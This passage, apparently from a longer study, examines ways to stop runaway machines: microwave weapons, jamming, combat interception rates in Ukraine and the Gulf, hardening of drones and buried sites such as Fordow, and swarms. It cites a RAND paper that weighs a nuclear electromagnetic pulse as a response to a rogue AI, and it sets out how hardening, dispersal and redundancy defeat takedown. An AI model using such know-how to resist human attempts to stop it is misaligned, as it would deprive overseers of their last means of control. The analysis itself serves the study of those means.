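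Two later tests are relevant to machines that jammers cannot stop. In December 2025, Leonidas disabled a fibre-optic drone at a US government site. Epirus called this the first known case, but the test involved only one drone and the company again supplied the account. In June 2026, operators at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico fired an Army prototype derived from Leonidas at a swarm of 12 drones, and all 12 fell. Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attended the demonstration but gives neither the distance nor the type of drone. The Army was also testing its own microwave weapon, Honey Badger, that month, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says*.

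There was still no evidence from combat. Epirus had supplied the Army with six systems by May 2026, and a company official said that a live operational deployment should come soon (White, 2026, *General Dynamics Demonstrates Leonidas C-UAS Capability on AGV*). On 5 October the US government named four laser and microwave systems for a counter-drone pilot programme, according to Newsroom America (2026). Scoles reports that the military had chosen five domestic bases for the programme.

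### Range, power and friendly electronics

Army Recognition gives the range of the British demonstrator as up to 1 kilometre and its estimated energy cost as less than 10 pence a shot. Militarnyi's *Leonidas* cites the manufacturer's figure of up to 2 kilometres for the second-generation American system. Range is hard to increase because the beam spreads as it travels. At distance R, the power reaching each square metre is

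S = PG / 4πR²

where P is the transmitted power and G measures how tightly the antenna focuses it. Doubling the range therefore takes four times the power, or a beam that is four times as concentrated. Epirus says the newer Leonidas has more than twice the range of the old one with about 30% more power. The extra power alone would add only about 14%, so most of the improvement must come from a tighter beam, more disruptive pulses or a different way of measuring range.

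A short-range weapon has little time to stop a fast drone. Butterworth-Hayes lists a speed of 185 km/h for the basic Russian Shahed and 600 km/h for the jet-powered Geran-5. The slower drone crosses one kilometre in about 19 seconds and the faster one in 6. A drone also keeps its momentum after its electronics are disabled. If air resistance is ignored, a drone that loses control at 600 km/h and 100 metres up travels another 750 metres before it lands, possibly with a live warhead. The public tests whose targets are known mostly used small drones, so they provide little evidence about large, fast ones.

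Thales has not disclosed the weapon's power or the drone models at Pershore, and Army Recognition points out that outsiders therefore cannot judge how it would perform against hardened military drones. Shielding could reduce the weapon's effect, but it would have to leave the drone's sensors and motors working.

The beam can also disrupt friendly and civilian equipment. Army Recognition lists friendly radios, radars, vehicles, medical electronics and civilian infrastructure as unresolved concerns. Its *U.S. Army Tests Mobile Microwave Drone Killer System for Ammunition-Free Air Defense* adds friendly drones and says commanders will need clear rules for using the weapon near them. Epirus' selective-targeting scenario suggests that a precise beam can spare a neighbouring drone under controlled conditions, but the beam continues past its target and could still affect a hospital behind it.

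### Controls that depend on the machine's design

A last resort has to work without the machine's cooperation, and jamming only partly meets that condition. The drone doesn't have to obey the jammer, but it must depend on a signal the jammer can reach and respond harmlessly to losing it. Protocol takeover requires more, because the drone has to accept false commands and carry them out. Both methods therefore depend on design choices that the drone's makers can change in the next version. Russia used antennas and cables to remove much of this vulnerability within about three years, without anything close to full autonomy.

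Jamming a control link is least useful against the kind of runaway that owners have had to chase. The Hellcat over California and the Reaper over Afghanistan had already lost their links, so jamming would have had no effect, and false commands would have needed a working receiver. Spoofing might have diverted the Reaper if it was navigating by satellite, but the Hellcat had no satellite navigation to spoof.

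Microwaves can damage a machine's electronics whether or not it depends on a link, so autonomy by itself gives no protection. A machine that navigates and tracks targets alone needs its on-board electronics at least as much as a remotely piloted one does. The defender still has to find the machine and have it within range and in the line of sight. Today's microwave weapons reach one or two kilometres, while the anti-aircraft cannon that Norsk Luftvern describes can hit a drone at roughly three.

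## Kinetic takedown: the interception record in Ukraine and the Gulf

Guns, missiles and interceptor drones don't rely on a drone's signals, so better antennas and fibre-optic cables give no protection against them. Two wars tested these weapons on a large scale in 2026. Russia launched thousands of long-range drones at Ukraine every month, and the Gulf states reported more than 2,300 drones in the first 12 days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, by Wouters's count. The results are the best available evidence on how often people can destroy machines already flying towards them.

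Most of that evidence consists of interception rates, which measure the share of attacking machines that the defender reports as shot down or electronically suppressed. A drone that gets past the defence is called a leaker.

### How each weapon works and what limits it

Guns are the simplest way to shoot down drones. Ukraine's mobile fire groups drive to where they expect drones to pass and shoot at them. When a drone flies straight at a gun with a range of 3 kilometres, the crew has 58 seconds to fire before it is overhead if it is an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed, and 18 seconds if it is a jet flying at 600 km/h. Most drones pass to one side, which leaves less time, and crews that aim by eye need reasonably clear weather.

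A guided missile is faster than any drone and reaches much further. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (2026), by Fainberg and Fadlon of Tel Aviv University, lists medium-range systems in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that can engage targets 40 to more than 100 kilometres away. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) that a fast, jet-powered drone is "simply another aerial target" for conventional air defence. The difficulty is having enough missiles, since each costs far more than the drone it destroys. Launchers close to the front also risk being hit.

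Aircraft can fly to where the drones are. Ukraine uses F-16 and Mirage fighters, and the UAE has used fighters and Apache helicopters. These aircraft need pilots, maintenance and their own supply of missiles, and friendly air defences can shoot them down by mistake. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kuwait's air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down.

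Interceptor drones are the cheap alternative, at around $2,300 for a typical Ukrainian model. In May 2026 the fastest known models reached 340 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones*. An interceptor that chases its target from behind closes a gap d in a time

t = d / (v₁ − v₂)

where v₁ is the interceptor's speed and v₂ the target's. Against a Shahed at 185 km/h, it closes a gap of 5 kilometres in just under two minutes, flying 11 kilometres to do so. It never catches a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h. It can still meet one head-on, but the two then approach each other at 840 km/h and cover the last 500 metres in about two seconds. A pilot watching a video feed can correct very little in that time, which is one reason Ukrainian developers want to automate the whole engagement.

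A single interceptor often misses. CSIS cites Ukrainian officials who put the success rate of interceptors in combat above 60%. At 60%, if attempts were independent, two would stop 84% of targets and three would stop 94%. Repeated attempts require more time, trained crews and drones, and there may be time for only one attempt against a fast target.

A laser damages a drone by heating one spot until something burns through or fails. The light arrives almost instantly, so the target's speed matters less than it does for a gun or an interceptor. But the beam has to stay on the drone long enough to do damage, and cloud, fog and dust weaken it. Wouters describes the American Locust laser as a short-range defence against swarms and counts only 15 to 20 in US service in March 2026. Ukraine's military does not mention lasers among the means it used in October (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian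 air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, 2026). The combat figures are therefore evidence about older weapons and interceptor drones, and provide almost none about lasers.

### Ukraine's race with faster drones

Ukraine destroyed about 64% of Shahed-type drones in the first ten months of 2025, down from 68% in 2024, while launches quadrupled, according to a Sky News report based on CSIS data and carried by Black Country Radio. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, gives higher official rates of 80.2% for December 2025 and 90% for March 2026. The two sets of figures are not safely comparable, because the March total includes drones that Ukraine jammed and the CSIS figures may exclude them.

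Interceptor drones probably account for much of the improvement. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March than in February. The number of drones they destroyed is much less clear. The defence minister at the time credited them with more than 33,000 in March alone, according to Euromaidan Press, while *A war of drones* gives a total of more than 3,500 by May. The larger figure covers drones of every type. Russia launched only 6,462 long-range drones in March, so most of the 33,000 must have been small ones near the front.

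Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range drones in May, the most in any month until then, and Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95%, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). If that rate held all month, about 375 got through.

By then Russia had faster drones. The Geran-3, a Shahed with a jet engine, reaches about 370 km/h, the Geran-4 about 500 km/h and the Geran-5 about 600 km/h. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) explains that these drones burn so much fuel at full speed that on long flights they slow to the pace of ordinary Shaheds, and interceptors can catch them. Russia therefore often used them against cities within a few hundred kilometres of the launch site, where they could fly fast most of the way. In mid-May it was still launching only 10 to 12 a day, apparently as an experiment.

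The experiment ended that summer. The launch counts below for June and July come from Harasym and colleagues, and the August count comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, an informal adviser to Ukraine's president, quoted by Euromaidan Press. The later interception rates are official. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's figures for September and those given by the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, on 6 December. *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026) gives the General Staff's figures for one week in November.

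| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Jet drones stopped | Slower drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | – | – |
| July | about 1,500 | – | – |
| August (to the 30th) | over 2,500 | – | – |
| September | 2,730 | 55% | – |
| October | about 4,000 (estimate) | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | – | at least 80% | 95–100% |

The October estimate combines two official statements. The armed forces reported destroying 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds of all types. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jets among the drones intercepted, which leaves 2,171 ordinary Shaheds. If those were 89% of the ordinary Shaheds launched, about 2,440 were launched, and the other 4,030 or so Shaheds were jets. Ukraine would then have stopped 67% of the jets, which is close enough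 to the published 66% to suggest that both statements use the same count.

The rising interception rate makes the defence look more successful than it was. About 1,230 jets got through in September, about 1,350 in October, and 255 in the November week, equivalent to about 1,090 in 30 days. The rate had risen by 22 percentage points since September, but the number getting through had fallen by only about a tenth, because Russia was launching so many more jets. Drapatyi seems to have seen it this way too, calling the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

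Jets made up 59% of the drones Russia launched in that November week. Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*), so jets were about 78% of the drones it missed. Ukraine shot down 83% of all drones that week, compared with 90% in March. The jets could account for the whole difference, since Ukraine still shot down 91% of the slower drones.

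Interception rates also varied a lot from one attack to the next, so a rate above 80% in one attack did not mean Ukraine could achieve it regularly. On 30 September Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jet drones in 12 hours, or 84%, according to NV. Two days earlier, Zelensky had put the average in large attacks at 57% for jet drones and 70% for ordinary drones. In late October the General Staff still reported a rate of nearly 60% against the Geran-4, with 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*).

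Much of the recovery probably came from weapons that Ukraine already had. At the end of August, KEYT reported that Zelensky had acknowledged that combat aircraft were the main protection against jet drones, although the air force was small and already stretched. Drapatyi said in December that F-16s brought down 40% of all the jet drones, but that Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles for both its F-16s and its MiG fighters. A defence that depends so heavily on one aircraft could get worse quickly if the missiles ran out.

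### Speed, and the missiles needed to match it

Ballistic missiles are an extreme case because they descend at several times the speed of sound. Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in September, October and most of November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The air force did not publish the number launched, but Frontline Data Lab, a research group that works from open sources, estimated it at 331, which makes the interception rate about 8%.

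The 8% interception rate for ballistic missiles reflects a shortage of interceptors as well as the missiles' speed, so comparing it with 77% for jet drones and 91% for slower ones somewhat overstates the effect of speed. Ukraine relies on American Patriot missiles to stop ballistic ones, and Zelensky said it was receiving only 12 a month, about a quarter of the earlier supply. At that rate, three months of deliveries would provide 36 interceptors, enough to stop 11% of the 331 ballistic missiles if every interceptor destroyed one. Ukraine may have had some left from earlier deliveries, but it could not have come anywhere near 77%.

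The UAE had many more interceptors and reported a very different result. By 10 March it had destroyed 241 of the 262 Iranian ballistic missiles it had detected, or 92%, and most of the others had fallen into the sea. Iranian missiles may be easier to hit than Russian ones, and both rates depend on what governments chose to publish. Even so, the contrast suggests that very fast machines can be stopped. Their speed rules out guns and cheap interceptors, which leaves the defender with a few expensive weapons that can run out.

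### The Gulf states against Iranian drones

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states and the US bases there. The UAE, which published the fullest figures, faced about two-thirds of the drones detected in the first week of March, by CSIS's count.

On 3 March, Reuters (2026) reported official totals showing that the UAE had intercepted 755 of 812 drones, or 93%, and that the other 57 had fallen on its territory. Five days later the total was 1,342 of 1,422, or 94%, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The last full breakdown, in Sharjah24's *UAE air defenses intercept 8 ballistic missiles and 26 drones* (2026), is for 10 March. By then the UAE had stopped 1,385 of 1,475 drones, and 90 had fallen in the country. Nine of the 35 drones that day got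 through, compared with about two at the earlier average rate.

After that, the ministry stopped publishing the number of failures. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) notes that the ministry also replaced "detected" with "engaged". An engaged drone may or may not have been hit, so nobody could calculate an interception rate from the new figures. The change may have been unrelated to the bad day. One analyst quoted by Breaking Defense thought the UAE wanted to avoid telling Iran how many interceptors it had used. Another suspected that Gulf states were running short.

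This makes later estimates hard to trust. Fainberg and Fadlon write that the UAE intercepted 2,256 drones before the ceasefire of 8 April, and that available data suggest an interception rate consistently above 95%. But the rate in the official drone figures up to 10 March is 93% to 94%, and later figures may include drones that were engaged and missed. Fainberg and Fadlon acknowledge that wartime censorship makes the rates hard to verify.

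Other countries published less. In the Reuters list, Qatar had intercepted 24 of 39 drones (62%) and 98 of 101 ballistic missiles. Bahrain reported destroying 91 drones but did not say how many had attacked. Army Recognition adds that Kuwait reported monitoring and intercepting 384 drones, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman had released no official figures at that point. Wouters puts the overall interception rate for missiles and drones at around 90% for the first 12 days.

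In Qatar, unlike in Ukraine, the faster weapons were easier to stop. The sample of drones is small, but there is a plausible explanation. Jean-Loup Samaan, a researcher in Singapore, told Breaking Defense that most Gulf defences were built against missiles and rockets, and that drones are hard for radar to detect because they fly low and can change course. The Scorpions at Palmdale had similar trouble with a target much slower than the bombers they were built to stop.

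Some drones that got through also damaged the radars used to detect later ones. Wouters writes that the defences failed to prevent the loss of a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar and parts of at least two other expensive radars in the first days. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Breaking Defense that losing early-warning radars helped some later drones reach their targets.

Attacks continued long after the ceasefire. Bahrain again reported successful interceptions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bahrain, Kuwait Intercept Iranian Aerial Attacks* (18 November 2026).

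### Faults in the interception rate

Every rate given so far, except the one for ballistic missiles in Ukraine, uses the defender's own counts of attackers and of those stopped. Governments at war have reasons to look successful. They can also make honest mistakes, such as counting a drone twice because two crews claimed it. Drones that no radar detects may be missing from both counts, and if enough are missing, the published rate is too high.

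"Stopped" covers jammed drones as well as destroyed ones. A jammed drone may crash in a field, but it may also come down on a house with its warhead intact. A drone that the defence fails to stop may still miss its target or break down on the way. The share of drones stopped is therefore only loosely related to how much damage an attack does.

Decoys are probably the largest source of confusion. Russia sends cheap drones such as the Parodiya along with the armed ones, to draw fire and confuse radar operators. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, found that only 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched that December were strike drones. At the official interception rate of 80.2%, about 1,016 drones got through. Ukraine therefore stopped somewhere between 67% of the strike drones, if every drone that got through was armed, and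 100%, if every one was a decoy.

How decoys affect the official interception rate depends on what crews chose to shoot at. Crews who can recognise a decoy may let it pass to save ammunition, which lowers the rate but improves the defence. If crews can't tell decoys from real weapons and decoys are easier to hit, decoys raise the rate.

The same problem affects the October figures. The defence ministry counted 4,455 slower drones intercepted, including decoys and a light drone called the Gerbera, which Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) also classes as a decoy. Of these, 2,171 were ordinary Shaheds, so the other 2,284, just over half, were Gerberas and Parodiyas. The table's 89% for October excludes them but its 91% for November includes them, so the two-point rise may not be a real improvement.

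The rates are still evidence that jets get through more often than slow drones. The gap appears in every official comparison from September to December, and it is too large to be a product of the counting. Officials also had no obvious reason to announce that almost half of the jets were getting through. A difference of a few percentage points between two months, or between Ukraine and the UAE, is much weaker evidence.

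### How long each side took to adapt

Russia's attacks with propeller-driven Shaheds began to grow sharply in the summer of 2024, according to a researcher quoted in The Kyiv Independent. Ukraine proved its interceptor drones in combat in 2025. By March 2026, roughly 20 months after the increase began, it was mass-producing them and using them on a large scale.

Russia's next step, the jet-powered Geran-3, took almost as long. Ukrainian intelligence reported in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production, and Ukrainska Pravda dates the first wreckage to early June. RBC-Ukraine's *Jet-powered Shaheds spotted over Ukraine* (2025) reports that the air force confirmed up to eight jet drones in one day at the end of July 2025. Mass use began in July 2026, 17 months after the first intelligence report and 13 months after the first wreckage. That was only four months after interceptors had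 begun to work at scale, because Russia had started work on the jets well before it needed them.

Ukraine's defence against jet drones was still incomplete in December. By the end of May it had interceptors that could catch a jet drone at cruising speed, but Aris (2026), in *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors*, reports that in July the drones flew at up to 750 km/h and the interceptors at about 300. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on 21 August. By late September combat units were using the first weapons designed to counter jets, though not in large numbers. Ukraine reached 80% about five months after the mass attacks of July and 22 months after the first intelligence report. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

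Judging from these cases, a new machine, or a new defence against one, probably takes one to two years to develop and produce in quantity, and then affects the interception rate within about five months. This estimate is rough because it is based on three overlapping cases and on the dates when the machines and defences became public. Both sides were also fighting for survival and had large industries working on the problem, so adaptation may well be slower elsewhere.

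For a last resort, results from early in a cycle are more relevant than later ones. Ukraine's 95% interception rate in May came after years of practice against much the same aircraft. Its first published monthly rate against large numbers of jets was 55%, even with radars running day and night, crews on duty and standing permission to fire. People trying to stop an unfamiliar machine would probably start closer to 55%, and they might not have five months to improve.

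A defence that already exists elsewhere may not help much either. Wouters writes that Ukraine offered the United States a plan for defending against Shaheds more than six months before the war with Iran, and that the Americans turned it down. They began sending 10,000 Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East only after the first days of attacks, and he found that the crews apparently lacked the training to use them.

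## Hardening: making machines survive attack

Hardening means changing a machine or building so that it keeps working after an attack that would otherwise disable it. Russia's jet-powered drones instead got past Ukraine's defences by being hard to reach, and nothing suggests they were harder to damage once hit.

Hardening lowers the chance that a weapon disables a machine it has reached. Other defenses act at different steps of the takedown chain. Speed and height are forms of evasion, which makes a machine harder to reach. Dispersal means spreading things out so that one attack cannot reach them all, which also makes a machine harder to find. Redundancy makes a machine harder to keep stopped, because spare parts or copies take over from whatever the attack destroys.

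Iran combined several of these methods at Natanz, its largest plant for enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. It hardened the plant by putting the main hall underground. The plant also had backup generators, but the attacks of June 2025 destroyed both the generators and the main power supply, a common-cause failure. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that Iran later scattered at least 19 cooling units around the site, probably so that another strike would not destroy them all.

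### Weight, heat and cost

Protection of a given thickness takes up a larger share of a small machine's weight than of a large one's. An aluminium shell one millimetre thick, far too thin to stop a bullet, weighs about 1.5 kilograms if it encloses a box 30 centimetres on each side. For a box three metres on each side, the shell weighs about 146 kilograms, 100 times as much, but the box holds 1,000 times as much. A drone weighing a few kilograms would lose much of its payload to the smaller shell, whereas a ground vehicle of several tonnes could easily carry the larger one. An aircraft also uses energy to hold up every extra kilogram for as long as it flies, while extra weight in a building mostly costs money.

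A closed shell traps heat from the machine's motors and computers. The machine then needs extra cooling equipment or openings, and each opening could let an attack in. A metal shell can also block the machine's radio signals and camera views.

Owners can save weight and money by protecting only the most important parts. The Whole Building Design Guide says that electromagnetic shielding can cover a whole structure, a single room or one piece of equipment, and that metal boxes are particularly suitable for small equipment.

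### How much a metal wall keeps out

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives figures for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space, which he considered as a possible response to a rogue AI. The fast first part of the pulse is the most dangerous to electronics, and its strength can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding. For field strength, the decibel scale works like this:

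shielding in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(field outside / field inside)

Twenty decibels of shielding cuts the electric field tenfold, from 50,000 volts per metre outside to 5,000 inside. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, but still a significant amount.

The pulse does most of its damage by creating high voltages in wires and other conductors. At full strength it would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components. Inside the metal building, the same antenna would pick up about 50 volts. But if voltage rises in proportion to length, a ten-centimetre wire inside the building would pick up about 500 volts. Long cables make equipment more vulnerable, and a cable that enters from outside can carry a surge past the wall.

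A tenfold cut would also make the microwave weapons that armies are testing against drones much less effective. For the same effect, an attacker would have to transmit 100 times the power or, because the beam spreads with distance, come ten times as close, say to 100 metres instead of one kilometre. This assumes that the shield blocks microwaves as well as it blocks the pulse, which may be wrong because shielding varies with frequency.

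These figures are not enough to predict whether a particular device would break. According to Vermeer, that also depends on other factors, including which way the wires point, whether the device is switched on and how its components are connected. Modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much. Some devices would only need a restart, while others would fail permanently. Vermeer concludes that nobody can settle the question without setting off a real pulse.

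### The strike on Fordow

Deeply buried buildings are among the hardest targets to destroy because they stay in place and can be shielded by more rock than anything mobile could carry. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, at a reported depth of at least 80 metres according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). Israel controlled the air during its attacks in June 2025, but CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that it had no weapon able to penetrate that deep. The United States had the GBU-57, a bomb weighing more than 13 tonnes, but even that reportedly penetrates only about 60 metres.

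American bombers solved the problem on 22 June by dropping six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the plan at a briefing transcribed in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). The first bomb at each shaft was to remove a concrete cap that Iran had added in the preceding days, the next four were to go down the shaft and explode inside, and the sixth was a spare. The planners wanted blast and pressure to spread through the tunnels and wreck the equipment, so they did not need to bring down the mountain.

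The preparation took more than 15 years. In 2009 an officer of the agency began studying intelligence on the site, and a colleague soon joined him. They watched Iran dig the tunnels and install the ventilation and electrical systems, and realised that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant. Engineers then developed the GBU-57, with hundreds of test shots. People facing a hardened machine in an emergency would be unlikely to have such detailed intelligence, and even less likely to have a bomb built for the purpose.

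### Confirming a kill

Damage to a buried facility is harder to confirm than the crash of a drone. At Fordow, satellite images showed holes in the mountain but not the hall beneath it. Decker Eveleth, a satellite imagery specialist quoted by The New Arab, said the hall was too deep for anyone to judge the damage from such images.

Caine could be confident that the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded, partly because pilots had seen the explosions. For the damage inside, he relied mostly on modelling. Modelling is a weak check if it used the same information about the tunnels as the targeting, because an error in that information could make the bombs miss the equipment while the model still predicted success. Caine said that the armed forces leave damage assessment to the intelligence agencies instead of judging their own work. That helps, but the agencies may have relied on some of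 the same information.

Estimates soon diverged. Caine's initial assessment, quoted in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*, was "extremely severe damage and destruction" at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment facilities. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recounts how widely estimates of the delay to Iran's program varied. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency expected it to last a few months, according to an assessment that leaked within three days. Hegseth, the defense secretary, spoke of years and Trump of decades, and the Pentagon's spokesman gave a figure of one to two years a week later. Hegseth dismissed the leaked assessment as preliminary and "low confidence", according to Euronews (2025).

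Some of this disagreement may arise because the damage to Fordow and the delay to Iran's nuclear program are separate questions. A bomb could wreck Fordow completely and still delay Iran by only a few months, if Iran had enough uranium and spare centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich it) to start again elsewhere. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, said in Ynet's *IAEA chief* that satellite images could not show the full damage but that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer active. His statement covers only the plant, so it is compatible with either a short or a long delay.

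Later evidence points to serious damage at Fordow. Albright and colleagues found the site nearly dormant in images from November 2025. Iran had filled in the bomb holes but left the tunnel entrances blocked with soil, and it would have to repair the ventilation before the plant could run again. They called the damage only "likely significant". Hall and Schneid (2026) report that in March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in writing that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. At the hearing, according to Al-Monitor (2026), she said Iran was trying to recover from "severe damage".

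The United States and Israel hit Iran's main nuclear sites again in 2026, so later reports can't separate the effects of the June 2025 strikes. In October 2026, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the facilities damaged in either year, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that in mid-November Iran still had not let inspectors return to any site bombed in June 2025.

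A long silence is fairly good evidence that a strike on an enrichment plant worked, because a running plant needs air, power and deliveries that satellites would probably reveal. It is weaker evidence for a machine that could lie idle and start again later. Suppose an attacker thinks a strike had an 80% chance of working. Seeing no activity afterward raises that chance to 89% if a surviving target would show activity half the time, but only to 82% if it would show activity one time in ten.

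Uncertainty about whether an attack worked also reduces the value of a second attempt. Two attempts, each with a 53% chance of success, give a 78% chance overall only if the attackers know when the first has failed. If they recognise just half of their failures, the overall chance drops to about two in three. Fordow's planners partly avoided this problem by sending spare bombs without waiting for confirmation, but doing so can waste bombs, which matters when they are scarce.

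Even a confirmed hit on the centrifuges would have left the uranium unaccounted for. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran probably still had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if enriched further, most of it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Experts think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. In June 2025 the United States hit the tunnel entrances with cruise missiles but did not try to reach the tunnels with its largest bombs. Albright and colleagues think Iran regained access to one entrance within days. By November Iran had rebuilt that entrance and apparently added two thick barriers to stop a missile from flying straight in.

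### Does the attacker or the target have the advantage?

An attacker needs to deliver energy to only one vulnerable point once, so the target has to protect all of them all the time. With small drones this usually favours the attacker, because a gun crew can easily fire a slightly heavier shell, while armour reduces the drone's range or payload. It can favour the attacker against buildings too. CSIS describes dropping a second bomb into the crater left by the first so that it explodes deeper. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test weapons that may penetrate further than the GBU-57.

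But attackers cannot always add more energy. Vermeer notes that the electromagnetic pulse levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre, after which a bigger warhead does little to strengthen it. Only the B-2 bomber can deliver the GBU-57 in combat, and CSIS says the stock of these bombs is limited. Nuclear weapons could supply far more energy. Croucher cites a 2005 National Research Council study which found that a 300-kiloton penetrating warhead could severely damage granite tunnels about 150 metres down, but that no such warhead could go deep enough to contain its own blast. Because of the fallout, this would be a credible last resort only against an extreme danger.

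The attack on Fordow also depended on its ventilation shafts, a weakness that Iran could try to remove elsewhere. Since 2020 Iran has been digging a complex under Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometres south of Natanz. Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran's nuclear centrifuges from bombing* (2026) describes the rock there as tough and volcanic. CSIS cites estimates that the complex lies 80 to 100 metres deep, but cautions that the piles of excavated rock show only how much Iran has dug, not in which direction. The entrances bend, which could stop a missile from flying straight in and weaken the shock wave from an explosion outside. The complex must have ventilation, but outsiders do not know whether its shafts offer the same route as Fordow's. If they don't, much of what the planners learned at Fordow may be of little use.

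Israel reportedly believes that Iran has moved centrifuges into the mountain. CSIS studied six years of satellite images and could neither confirm nor refute this, but it doubted that the complex was ready to enrich uranium because construction was continuing. Croucher argues that the uncertainty protects Iran better than the granite does, because each strike would start another argument about what had survived. He may be overstating this, since he admits that secret intelligence could be much clearer than public evidence.

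The target's owner can make a similar mistake by hardening against one kind of attack and neglecting another. Gulf News' *What we know about the damage done to Iran's nuclear program* reports that the IAEA believed an Israeli strike had destroyed most or all of the centrifuges in the underground plant at Natanz by cutting off its electricity. Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them, so the roof's thickness made no difference. Later, two American bombs probably hit the hall directly.

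Pickaxe Mountain will also need power, air, staff and deliveries. An attacker could therefore try to make the tunnels useless without destroying them. A task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which Croucher counts among the hawks, would accept a site that was "inoperable and inaccessible". Croucher also cites analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who warned that Iran would probably start digging its way back in almost at once if nobody struck again. CSIS considers it unsustainable to bomb Iran every few months.

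## Swarms: more machines than a defence can engage

A large group of machines can get past a defence even if none of them is hardened and every hit is fatal, because the defender may run out of time or ammunition before the attacker runs out of machines. This is true even if each drone is as easy to shoot down as the stray Reaper over Afghanistan.

Large groups of drones are often all called swarms, though they differ in how much their members coordinate. In a mass raid, many drones fly on the same night along routes planned in advance. In a timed salvo, planners also match the routes and launch times so that the drones arrive together, but the drones don't communicate with one another. In a true swarm, the drones share information in flight and divide the work, so if the defence shoots one down, another can take over its target.

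Official usage of "swarm" can be looser. *Pentagon's counter-drone office to demo swarm destruction in 2024* (Judson, 2023) quotes a US definition that requires only "coordinated behavior to achieve a common objective", which a well-timed salvo would arguably meet.

### Raids, salvos and swarms by late 2026

Ukrainian drone raids on Russia grew much larger during 2026. In June, a night with 660 drones ranked among the heaviest of the war, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine unleashes one of its heaviest drone bombardments of Russia* (2026). Russia reported shooting down 1,336 on the night of 15–16 November (ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026)), exceeding the previous record of 1,254 on 29 October (The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*). It reported another 1,246 on 28 November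 (CBS News' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026)).

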